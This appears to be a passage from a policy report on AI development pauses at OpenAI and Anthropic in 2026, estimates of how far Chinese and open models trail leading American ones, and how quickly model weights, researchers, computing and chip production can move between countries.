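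Two rivals launched models around this time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Developing a leading model takes months, so both companies must have done most of the work before OpenAI announced its first pause. Claude Opus 5.5 also came out before OpenAI announced the second. As with Hualan Chen's 2013 bird-flu study, the publication date is weak evidence of when the work began.

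A rival could still have released a nearly finished model early to win customers while OpenAI was in trouble. This effect of the pause would be real but small, since the model would have appeared soon anyway. Internal release schedules from July and August would show whether it happened. Extra work started because of the pauses would probably not lead to a new model until 2027.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

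By contrast, the best-documented reaction from a rival was to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

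Smaller experiments continue during the pause and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is transferring more than a hundred other employees. This suggests that a short pause might not send researchers to competitors if they have other work to do where they are, as biologists did during the recombinant DNA moratorium.

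Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of its strongest models on 9 November. The blogger accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

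Anthropic's customers had no immediate reason to switch to a competitor, because the delay affects a future model. Any loss of customers would come later in 2027, if the next model arrives late and a competitor's is better. The company told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

In an earlier and longer case, Anthropic did not release its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. This is his own estimate, and he had an interest in showing that caution set the company back. If it is right, rivals caught up partly because they continued working while Anthropic waited.

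### How far the followers trail

Estimates of the gap between leaders and followers differ partly because they compare different things. A model in the table counts as open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open models with the best models overall | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Two Chinese models with leading models, on cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |
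| Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open models with the best models overall | 3–6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | November 2026 | The best Chinese models with earlier American ones, across dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

The lags of four months in May and six and a half months in November do not show that China fell further behind over the summer, because not all open models are Chinese and the gap on hacking tasks may differ from the gap in mathematics or writing. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, close to the later figures.

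Tom's Hardware forecasts that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has restricted access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Some of any increase would come from the strong models that American companies released in the autumn. It would also be hard to tell how much each measure contributed, since both took effect within a few months of each other.

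None of these figures shows how fast Chinese developers would work if American ones stopped, because they all come from periods when Chinese developers could still learn from American developers who were ahead. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic don't show this either, because other American companies continued and both companies kept offering their existing models.

### What moves quickly and what moves slowly

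Model weights are the easiest thing to move because they are computer files. A thief or a departing employee could send them abroad quickly, and developers of open models give theirs away. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder. But a company still needs many chips to serve a stolen model to many customers or to train a better one.

Researchers can also move within weeks if another country admits them and an employer wants to hire them. Many are already outside the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. A pause might persuade more to stay or return, although there is no sign yet that the short company pauses had this effect.

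Renting computers can be almost as quick if someone has already built them and is allowed to rent them out, but that permission can change suddenly. In early November 2026, the American company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

Chip production is much harder to move. Four years after the first US controls on advanced chips, Huawei still makes only a small fraction of what American companies do. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, explains that China also can't buy the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines for printing chips. DeepSeek and others are switching to Huawei's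 chips, but analysts expect these to fill only part of the gap by 2027.

Large data centres fall somewhere in between. Eli Lilly equipped its French laboratory in about three months, but building enough computing for one frontier AI company would take much longer. ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic was using roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, as much as all the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad for frontier training. The tracked sites in Johor and Batam grew by about 70,000 H100-equivalents a month in 2026. At that rate, building as much as Anthropic used would take about 17 months. A company could move faster by renting existing computers, including those that Chinese customers have to give up, but it would have to outbid others, and export rules might block the rental.

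Moving a whole national industry would take much longer. Before the November rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that large Chinese cloud companies would be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts of computing capacity abroad by 2029. That is about 7% of the 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that ChinaTalk expects the United States to have by the end of 2026.
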